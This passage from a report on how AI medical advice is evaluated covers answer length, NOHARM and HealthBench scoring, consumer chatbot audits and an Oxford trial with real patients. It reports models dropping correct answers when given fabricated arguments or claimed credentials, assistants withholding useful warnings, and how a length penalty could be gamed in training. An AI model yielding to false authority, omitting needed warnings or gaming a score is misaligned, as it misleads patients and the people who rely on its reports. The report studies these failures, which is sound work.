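|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 correct | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| No record given | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| 9 of 9 correct | 69.5% | 11.1% |

When advice came with no track record, Claude was about twenty times as likely to accept a correction as to abandon a right answer. It was probably less certain about the questions it had got wrong, and so easier to sway on them. A claim of a perfect record made good advice about twice as effective and bad advice about seven times as harmful.

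Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right. Good advice from a physician with a perfect record would raise accuracy by about 13.3 points ($0.192\times 0.695$), and bad advice would lower it by about 9.0 ($0.808\times 0.111$). If the physician is right with probability $q$, listening helps when

$$13.3\,q>9.0\,(1-q),\quad\text{so}\quad q>0.40$$

Most physicians would meet that standard on questions like these, but a patient who becomes convinced they have a rare disease after reading a forum might not. A user could also falsely claim to be a specialist with a perfect record.

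Explanations swayed the models more than credentials did. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave a valid explanation, compared with 36.4% when a specialist gave the right answer without one. But the models often couldn't tell a valid explanation from an invented one. When Zhu and colleagues gave them a plausible but fabricated argument for a wrong answer, the models abandoned about 30% of the answers they had first got right.

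## Are longer answers from current assistants less accurate?

The small research models trained on medical checklists wrote longer answers and made more mistakes, but patients don't use those models. The assistants patients use differ from one another in size, training data, web search, hidden reasoning and the instructions companies give them, so a mistake by one of them is weak evidence about the effects of preference training. Comparing their answers can still show whether longer ones tend to contain more mistakes, and sometimes why.

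### Why length and error might go together

An answer with 30 claims has more chances to include a false one than an answer with 10. Length and error could also rise together because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. An assistant may also write more when its reasoning is weak, adding background that makes a poor recommendation harder to spot.

Question difficulty alone can create a strong link between answer length and errors. Suppose an assistant answers 100 easy questions, 80 of them briefly, and gets 5% wrong at either length. It also answers 100 hard questions, 20 of them briefly, and gets 25% wrong at either length. Nine of its 100 short answers are wrong, compared with 21 of its 100 long ones. The long answers have more than double the error rate, even though length makes no difference to accuracy on any given question.

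To rule this out, researchers need several answers from the same model to the same question:

$$\text{errors}_{qmi}=a_{qm}+b\times\text{length}_{qmi}$$

Here $i$ labels the individual answers, and $a_{qm}$ gives each combination of question $q$ and model $m$ its own baseline, which absorbs the difficulty of the question. The number $b$ then measures how many extra errors come with each extra word. The three explanations predict different things about the longer of two such answers:

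| Explanation | False statements | Share of statements that are false | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More statements, more chances | More | The same | Equally reliable |
| Hard questions draw long answers | The same | The same | Equally reliable |
| Padding hides weak reasoning | More | Higher | Wrong more often |

Researchers should also assign answer length at random, for example by asking for 100 words in some runs and 400 in others. If weak reasoning causes long answers, requesting a longer answer shouldn't make the main recommendation worse.

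### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came close to this design in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). They varied response length in controlled experiments on general knowledge and found that longer responses had lower factual precision. They tested three possible causes: early mistakes leading to later ones, accuracy falling as more text builds up, and models running out of facts they know well. The last was the main cause.

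This adds a possibility that the table doesn't cover, that the main recommendation stays sound while the share of false statements rises. An assistant probably gives its most reliable information about warfarin and ibuprofen first, so the advice not to combine them should be more likely to be correct than a rule about spacing the doses that appears six sentences later.

The medical evidence from 2026 is less clear. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment, fuller answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The fall in precision that Ryu and colleagues measured may partly reflect sentences that were true but unnecessary. A longer medical answer very likely contains more false statements than a shorter answer to the same question. Whether the added statements are also less reliable probably depends on how much the model has learned about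 the subject.

### What NOHARM counts as harm

Counting false statements leaves out the harm done by missing advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both. Its benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford wrote to a specialist for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine culture or sending the patient to an emergency department. A panel of 29 physicians rated whether each action would help or harm the patient, and how badly, with three ratings per action. An error counts as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was.

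The version from July 2026 also presents each case in ten altered forms, which makes 1,100 items. An AI grader checks which of the listed actions an answer recommends. The main score combines precision and recall, and weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24 respectively.

The share of cases in which the advice could cause severe harm varies widely between systems:

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
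|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA, a tool for clinicians that searches a medical library | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.5% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The first and last figures come from *Independent benchmark* (2026), a page by AMBOSS, which sells LiSA but did not run the evaluation. The other two come from Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*. The benchmark used cases that a doctor found puzzling enough to ask a specialist about, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating its percentages as rates of harm in real care. Klaus and MacCarthy read too much into it when they write that medical advice from common assistants could cause severe harm 8.9% to 24.5% of the time.

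The rates also depend on the test setup. In the benchmark's first version, Llama 4 Maverick was statistically tied with the best model, which made at least one severe error in about 8.7% of cases. In the latest version, Maverick is the worst model. Every model in the first version had instructions either to maximise benefit or to avoid harm. The latest version also tests models without special instructions, which may explain part of the change.

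### Omissions and the case for length

More than 80% of the severe errors in the latest version of the benchmark are omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. This is partly due to how the benchmark works. In the first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but the figure would be 63.9% for a program that picked actions at random. The grader also doesn't score recommendations that don't match anything on the list, so, like other rubrics, it misses padding and bad advice that nobody anticipated.

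Assistants do make dangerous recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described another infusion as reasonable, with preventive drugs and a slower drip, but warned that a second reaction could be worse. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

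If omissions are the larger danger, making answers shorter could do more harm than good. As a rough illustration with numbers close to GPT-5.5's, suppose 37 of 100 cases each have one critical action. An assistant that recommends 30 of these actions, misses 7 and makes 2 dangerous recommendations has made 9 severe errors. Cutting a fifth of its recommendations at random would remove, on average, 6 critical ones and 0.4 dangerous ones, raising the total to 14.6.

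An assistant that dropped its least important recommendations first would do less damage than one that cut at random, and one that cut only background explanation would add no omissions. The calculation applies to removing recommendations, not to giving the same recommendations in fewer words.

The first version of NOHARM included a small test of this. Wu and colleagues gave some models one prompt that limited them to five recommendations unless more were necessary, and another that asked for as much benefit and as little harm as possible. When the prompt made the models less selective, GPT-5, which was already selective, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe. The prompts also differed in how strongly they warned against harm, so the number of recommendations may not be the only cause. Across 176 models and combinations of models, safety was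 highest at an intermediate level of selectiveness.

This may be why models that give more recommendations don't make clearly more or fewer harmful errors. The 31 models in the first version averaged between 5.1 and 14.4 recommendations per case, and the correlation between that average and the number of harmful errors was −0.17, which could easily be chance. Longer lists presumably avoided some omissions and added some bad advice.

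A longer answer can therefore be better despite its drawbacks. On 30 of the cases, the average model did better than ten internal medicine physicians at including every important action, by 15.6 percentage points, and was no more likely to recommend actions of doubtful value. The physicians could search the internet and medical references but not use AI. A longer answer can also correct a false belief behind the question, or explain that the advice changes in pregnancy or with kidney disease.

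A test that looks only for dangerous statements would miss all this. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions and commissions separately and finds that they rank models differently. Harm from commissions was low in most models, with average scores ranging from 0.09 for GPT-5.2 to 0.61 for a Mistral model, possibly because developers penalise harmful statements during training but often ignore unhelpful silence. That would push assistants towards saying too little. However, the benchmark's data don't directly test this explanation, and they did not support the prediction that models with more intensive safety training would withhold more.

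### What happens when a model has to be brief

Telling a model to be brief can also make what it does say less accurate. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025), the AI testing company Giskard changed the standing instructions given to well-known models and measured how well they resisted making things up. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable, by up to 20%. Giskard suggests that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it, so a model with little space tends to accept it.

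The same could happen in medicine. If the man asks how many hours he should leave between warfarin and ibuprofen, the shortest reply is a number, but a safe reply has to reject the question and explain why, which takes at least one more sentence. However, Giskard's questions weren't mainly medical, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

Penalizing length during training can also lower accuracy, as the drop in trivia accuracy in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment suggests. Older models also reasoned in the answer itself, so a short answer left less room for reasoning. Many current assistants reason before they start the visible answer, which should reduce this problem. But an assistant could still identify a warning in its reasoning and then omit it from the answer to save space.

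The latest version of NOHARM suggests that telling a model what to cover can matter as much as the length of its answer. Wu and colleagues tested models with no special prompt, and with a prompt that encouraged completeness and asked for about 200 or 500 words. General-purpose models needed this prompt to reach their best scores, while specialised clinical tools did not. The prompt changed both the content and the length of answers, so the gain over using no special prompt can't be attributed to either alone.

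The researchers also checked whether long answers were earning undeserved credit. When they reduced the recall score of any answer longer than the longest expert reference, the ranking of models barely changed (rank correlation above 0.99). This supports the ranking, but the published comparison uses answers to the 200-word prompt, and few of those can have been long enough for the penalty to matter much. It is therefore a weak test of what happens when answer length is unrestricted.

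### What audits of consumer chatbots found

NOHARM uses doctors' questions, while audits of consumer chatbots usually use questions that members of the public might ask. An audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open is one of the most widely reported. Houston (2026) wrote in The Irish Times that a fifth of the chatbots' answers in that audit were "highly problematic" (*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*).

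Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes a February 2025 study in which researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. An answer was considered problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

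BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They were consistently confident and gave few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The chatbots' references were only 40% complete on average, and none produced a fully accurate list.

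The audit did not test whether longer answers were worse, but open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. This may be because a list has more items that can be wrong, or because the open-ended questions were harder to answer safely at any length. For example, a question about which alternative clinics treat cancer is harder to answer safely than a closed question about whether vaccines cause autism.

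The 20% figure is also a poor guide to the answers patients get today. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They also tested old models, which PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

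A contest at Penn State in autumn 2024 used less hostile questions. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, invited students and staff to ask chatbots about real or imagined health problems. The 34 participants submitted 212 answers, and one physician rated each answer from 0 to 5 for validity and for harm. The researchers counted a validity score of 3 or more as accurate, and a harm score of 2 or less as not harmful:

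| Model | Answers | Accurate | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 212 | 76.2% | 67.3% |

More answers passed on accuracy than on harm, so at least 9% of answers were accurate by the researchers' standard but harmful by the physicians' ratings, possibly because they left something out. But the contest also offered $1,000 for the submission with the highest harm ratings, so some participants were probably trying to get bad answers. Each answer had only one rating, so a strict or lenient physician could also shift the results.

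According to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, answers were more accurate when the question was very specific or was 60 to 250 characters long. That range is for the question, not the answer, and people with complicated problems probably write longer questions. The answers were worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology and best in obstetrics and ear, nose and throat medicine, another sign that the subject strongly affects accuracy.

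Two narrower audits found more missing information than false information. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, none of 100 answers from five assistants, including GPT-5.5, contradicted guidelines or gave harmful advice. Kimi and Gemini left out more key information than the others. GPT-5.5 followed the guidelines most closely, scoring 2.63 out of 3, while Gemini scored 1.49. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* compared ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a medical chatbot called Docus. Their answers differed in length and detail. Several were incomplete, but none gave incorrect information about the vaccine. On a well-documented subject like this, a model apparently has enough reliable facts to fill a longer answer.

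Other failures are more dangerous. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama in which chatbots left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. They also recommended giving water to infants, which is unsafe, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A shorter answer could have left out the advice about water, but it would not have added the missing precautions.

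### Disappearing disclaimers

Disclaimers have become rarer in AI models' medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of models on medical questions and images, looking for disclaimers such as a statement that the model isn't a doctor or can't replace one. On questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. On images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

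Removing a disclaimer makes an answer slightly shorter but more authoritative in tone, so length and confidence can move in opposite directions. The fall in disclaimers is consistent with the finding that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, but that doesn't show that preference training caused it. Companies may also have removed disclaimers deliberately, because users found them tiresome or the models had become more accurate.

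Losing a stock disclaimer may not harm patients much, because a sentence that appears under every answer doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt. The man on warfarin would be worse off if the assistant also stopped saying when it was unsure about a particular dose or drug. Counting disclaimers can't show whether that has happened, because a model can drop the stock sentence and still express doubt where it matters.

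### Same question or different questions?

In some data, such as the clinicians' ratings on MOOVE, long answers seem to fail more often than short answers to other questions, though those figures are unconfirmed. Neither these ratings nor the audits separate answer length from question difficulty, so the link could exist even if length did no harm.

When the same model answers the same question at different lengths, whether the longer answers are less accurate depends on what counts as an error. Longer answers very probably contain more false statements. The share of statements that are false also rises with length on general-knowledge questions, but the medical evidence is mixed. The chance that the answer as a whole is wrong doesn't seem to rise reliably with length. Longer answers were slightly more accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated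 a system's answers as more accurate when they were the longer of the pair, though the length itself may have influenced their ratings.

There is little sign that current assistants write more to cover for weak reasoning, but few studies have checked. The audits scored one answer per question from each chatbot and did not vary its length, so they can't show whether a model's main recommendation is worse in its longer answers. For the man on warfarin, a longer answer is more likely to contain a false sentence but less likely to leave out the warning about black stools.

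## How can benchmark scores be corrected for length?

A benchmark that gives points for the warning about black stools will tend to score the longer answer higher, and its grader may miss the false sentence that came with the warning. OpenAI and several research teams therefore adjust medical scores for length. The size of the adjustment can determine which model ranks highest.

### Why longer answers score higher on HealthBench

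HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by the points available for wanted content, using rubrics that 262 physicians created, according to the paper's abstract on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* page. The calculation doesn't include length, but each added sentence could meet another criterion, and a true sentence usually doesn't lower the score.

*MeditronFO* suggests where the extra points come from. The project retrained six open models on medical answers written by a larger model, and all six then wrote longer answers on HealthBench. In the four that gained most, scores on completeness criteria rose by 19 to 32 points, while scores on accuracy criteria rose by 4 to 7. Communication quality fell in four of the six. Retraining changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so the gains can't be attributed to length alone.

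### OpenAI's adjustment

OpenAI introduced a correction in April 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and performance tests. The company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how much their scores rose with length, and turned the slope into a penalty:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-k\times\frac{\text{characters}-2000}{500}$$

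The correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer (a little over 300 words) unchanged, lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. It counts only the length of the final answer, not the model's hidden reasoning.

The penalty $k$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a separate test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. It is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses 34 broad criteria. The Consensus penalty may be small because a long answer has fewer extra criteria to meet. Models also already score about 95 there, so length has little room to raise the score.

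OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same penalties. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and Astra scores 56.9 with 1,760:

$$\text{GPT-5.5: }58.4-2.99\times\frac{313}{500}\approx 56.5$$

$$\text{Astra: }56.9+2.99\times\frac{240}{500}\approx 58.3$$

GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points before the length adjustment and trails by 1.8 after it. On HealthBench Professional, Astra scores higher with shorter answers, so it leads with or without the adjustment.

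The two system cards give identical figures for GPT-5.5, which makes it reasonable to put their results side by side:

| Model | HealthBench characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
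| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On HealthBench, ranking the models by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with only Astra out of place. Someone who looked only at raw scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at health since GPT-5.

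The results on HealthBench Professional are nearly the opposite. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers and had the lowest raw score, while Astra wrote the shortest and had the highest. OpenAI considers Professional more informative than the original HealthBench because gains on Professional have better predicted gains on the company's other internal tests. OpenAI also thinks the original is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise.

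### What the adjusted scores say about the suspected trade

The table is evidence against a steady drift towards longer answers. Average length on HealthBench has fallen by more than half since GPT-5.1, so a developer can evidently shorten answers even if raters like long ones. Astra's results on Professional also show that a newer model can do better while writing less.

Length-adjusted scores don't show that GPT-5.5's longer answers contained more mistakes. A HealthBench score combines accuracy with completeness, communication and other qualities, and the adjustment doesn't separate them. GPT-5.1 drops from first to last on HealthBench after the adjustment because it wrote so much, but the calculation doesn't check whether the extra text was true. Comparing different models also can't isolate the effect of preference training.

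Some of the adjusted rankings are fragile too. Dividing the raw lead by the difference in length gives the penalty at which two models would tie. For GPT-5.5 and Astra it is

$$k=\frac{58.4-56.9}{(2313-1760)/500}\approx 1.36$$

Any penalty above 1.36 points puts Astra ahead, so that reversal is fairly safe. For GPT-5 and Astra, the threshold is 2.71, close to OpenAI's penalty of 2.99. If the true slope were 2.6, GPT-5 would still score higher than Astra on HealthBench after the correction. The system cards give no margin of error for the slopes.

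The bonus for short answers can account for an entire improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every HealthBench evaluation. On the main one, Luna's adjusted score rose from 51.4 to 53.3 because its answers were 355 characters shorter, while its raw score fell from 50.9 to 50.7. Sol improved on both measures, from 50.9 to 52.1 raw and from 51.4 to 55.0 adjusted.

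### Measuring the slope by asking for more detail

OpenAI's method depends on getting the same model to write at several lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows how uncertain a slope can be. It compared concise, default and detailed answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 406 Chinese-language cases. DeepSeek's median length rose from about 500 characters for concise answers to 1,900 for detailed ones, and Qwen's rose from about 820 to 2,520.

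On written scenarios that stated the clinical question, DeepSeek's score rose by 7.9 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 10.4), and Qwen's by 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0). On real laboratory reports, the increases were 5.2 and 5.7. The researchers averaged the four increases to get 5.75 points, then applied that figure to ten models.

Adjusting for length did not change the ranking on laboratory reports. On the written scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3, falling from 45.3 to 40.7 while Kimi-K3 rose from 44.2 to 45.6. The average slope probably overcorrects some models and undercorrects others, because eight of the ten were not used to measure it. The researchers present the adjusted scores as a check on their results and say the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length.

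A slope of 5.75 per 1,000 characters is about 2.9 per 500, almost the same as OpenAI's figure for HealthBench. The match is probably a coincidence, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter and the two benchmarks score different tasks.

Borrowing a slope from another test is riskier still. For its HealthBench results, *MeditronFO* used a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, which it took from OpenAI's published evaluation code. In OpenAI's system cards, that is the penalty for HealthBench Professional, and the one for HealthBench is 2.99. The last column below recalculates each model's gain from retraining with the larger penalty:

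| Original model | Added characters | Raw gain | Gain with a penalty of 1.47 | Gain with a penalty of 2.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −10.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −3.7 |

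Four of the six models improved under the smaller penalty, but only OLMo-2-32B clearly improved under the larger one. The larger penalty may not be right here either, because the project used a different AI grader from OpenAI's. On a model that both had graded, the project's grader gave scores 6.9 points higher on HealthBench and 11.6 higher on Hard, but 6.4 lower on Consensus. A grader that differs this much could also reward length differently, so it is safest to measure the slope again with the grader in use.

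### Comparing answers of similar length

A benchmark based on pairwise choices can avoid the slope by using only pairs in which the two answers are about equally long. *MeditronFO* also did this. An AI judge compared each retrained model with its original on 516 questions, and the researchers then looked only at questions where one answer had between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many words as the other:

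| Original model | Retrained model's win rate, all questions | Win rate, similar lengths | Questions with similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 85.8% | 88 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.3% | 74.0% | 50 |
| Apertus-8B | 75.3% | 59.5% | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.1% | 69.8% | 217 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 45.5% | 44 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 50.5% | 58.3% | 6 |

The advantage of the Apertus-70B and Gemma versions hardly depends on length, but the Apertus-8B version's advantage shrinks a great deal when answers are matched for length. Matching is easy to understand and doesn't assume that every additional 500 characters has the same effect on the score.

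Matching also discards most of the data when one model usually writes more. The confidence interval for EuroLLM-22B on matched questions runs from 32% to 59%, so its apparent loss could be chance, and EuroLLM-9B has only six matched questions, which is too few to judge it. The remaining questions may also be unusual, because two models are more likely to write similar amounts when a question has a short, settled answer than when it needs explanation. A model that is better mainly because it explains difficult cases would lose that advantage in a matched comparison.

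### Correcting by regression

Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates what would have happened at equal lengths. The approach comes from general-purpose leaderboards. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* cites *Length-controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois and colleagues, as a precedent. A simple version adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(s_A-s_B)+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)]}}$$

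Here $s$ is the strength of each model, $\ell$ is the length of its answer and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the judge. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researcher sets the difference in length to zero. Suppose model A wins 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5, and its longer answers account for 0.3 of that. The remaining 0.2 gives a win rate of about 55% at equal lengths.

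The MedArena researchers applied this kind of correction to doctors' votes, and according to *MeditronFO*, their ranking of models remained stable. Regression works well when each model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. The retrained EuroLLM-9B wrote the longer answer on 99% of questions, so a regression would have to estimate the model's performance at equal lengths from almost no examples.

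### Where length penalties go wrong

None of the three corrections measures what the extra text contains. In the warfarin example, both answers score 75 out of 100 if the rubric deducts points for the four-hour rule. If the short answer has 200 characters and the long one has 3,000, OpenAI's HealthBench adjustment raises the short answer's score to 85.8 and lowers the long one's to 69.0, even though the short answer leaves out the warning signs.

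If the rubric doesn't include the four-hour rule, the long answer scores 100 before the adjustment and 94.0 after it. It still beats the short answer by eight points, even though it contains dangerous advice. The penalty is too small to make up for an error that the rubric doesn't cover, and a larger one would reduce the credit for useful warnings just as much.

The length adjustment deducts about 0.4 points for "Get urgent help if you have black stools or bleeding that won't stop", and about the same for a sentence telling the man to take the two drugs four hours apart. A penalty this small does little to discourage guessing. If a criterion is worth 5 points out of 100 and wrong claims carry no penalty of their own, a 100-character sentence loses 0.6 points for length, so adding it raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 12% chance of meeting the criterion.

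The harm from extra detail also depends on the situation, which a fixed penalty per character does not reflect. In its safety tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found the model's answers longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations. A parent asking about a feverish baby may need a short answer more than someone planning for surgery next month.

The slope reflects both relevant facts and padding, because a model asked for more detail adds both. Part of the rise in its score is therefore deserved, and OpenAI's penalty removes that part too. In effect, the adjusted score measures whether a model gets more points for its length than OpenAI's models typically did when they wrote more. That is useful if readers have limited time, but it isn't the score an unbiased grader would have given.

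A straight-line correction can't be right at every length, either. If the bonus for short answers has no upper limit, a blank answer on HealthBench Hard would gain 15.7 points, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score of 20.2. The correction is therefore unreliable far from the lengths used to measure it.

### Gaming the adjustment

OpenAI doesn't give models details of the length penalty in their prompts, which keeps them from adapting to it during the test. A developer who knows the rule could still train models on the adjusted score or use it to choose between versions. Cutting 500 characters raises the adjusted HealthBench score as long as the raw score falls by less than 2.99 points.

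Much of what such a developer would cut is padding, which the adjustment is meant to discourage. But cutting a sentence that no criterion covers also loses no points, and that sentence could be a warning the physicians didn't think of. The penalty counts characters, so it also favors jargon. "Avoid NSAIDs with warfarin (GI bleed)" is less than half as long as "Don't take ibuprofen or similar painkillers with warfarin, because your gut could bleed", but far less useful to most patients.

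There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Still, Lamparth and colleagues' experiment suggests that rewarding brevity in training may make a model less accurate.

### When to measure precision directly

If the concern is that longer answers contain more false statements, it is better to check the statements than to penalise length. The reward that combines precision with recall does this during training, and an evaluation can do it too. Checking statements requires a grader that can recognise false medical claims, which is harder than counting characters.

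A large improvement in factual accuracy may barely change a rubric score, with or without a correction for length. In one of its factuality tests, OpenAI uses an AI grader with web access to find errors in answers to difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rates on these prompts were more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. On HealthBench, Luna's raw score was slightly lower than Instant's, and its length-adjusted score was less than two points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests use different questions and OpenAI doesn't report factuality results for the medical prompts separately.

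Precision should be reported for whole answers as well as single claims, because patients may act on the whole answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because each answer made more claims.

Some errors are serious enough that no amount of correct content should make up for them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* gives an answer zero if it makes any of the safety-critical errors listed for that case. If the four-hour rule were on the list, the long warfarin answer would score zero, however complete the rest was. This method catches only errors the physicians anticipated, so it works best alongside a general check of the claims.

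Precision alone would also be easy to game. An assistant that said only "Don't combine them" would score 100%, so a benchmark should also measure omissions. A length correction is still useful when the added statements are all true and relevant but there are more than a patient can use.

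## What should medical evaluations measure in patients?

How much of an answer a patient can use depends on the patient as well as the text. A man on warfarin may stop reading before he reaches the warning about black stools, or he may never mention that he takes warfarin. A grader who sees only the answer has to assume that a correct answer leads the patient to the right decision. A large randomised trial at Oxford found that this assumption did not hold.

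### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two of ten everyday scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

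The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
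| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

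Part of the loss came from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign and something a doctor would have asked about.

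The rest of the loss came after the model had given the right suggestion. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants named one about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

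All three models are now old, and nobody in the trial was ill. Bean and colleagues didn't vary the length or tone of the answers, so we can't tell from the trial whether shorter or more cautious ones would have helped. But tone may have mattered to some people, since one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Why simulated patients didn't predict the result

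Real participants are slow to recruit, so many researchers use a language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial this way, with GPT-4o as the patient and ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

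Besides being too optimistic, the simulation was little use for showing which scenarios cause trouble. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, with wide margins of error. Simulated and real performance at naming conditions were unrelated. The simulated patients were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

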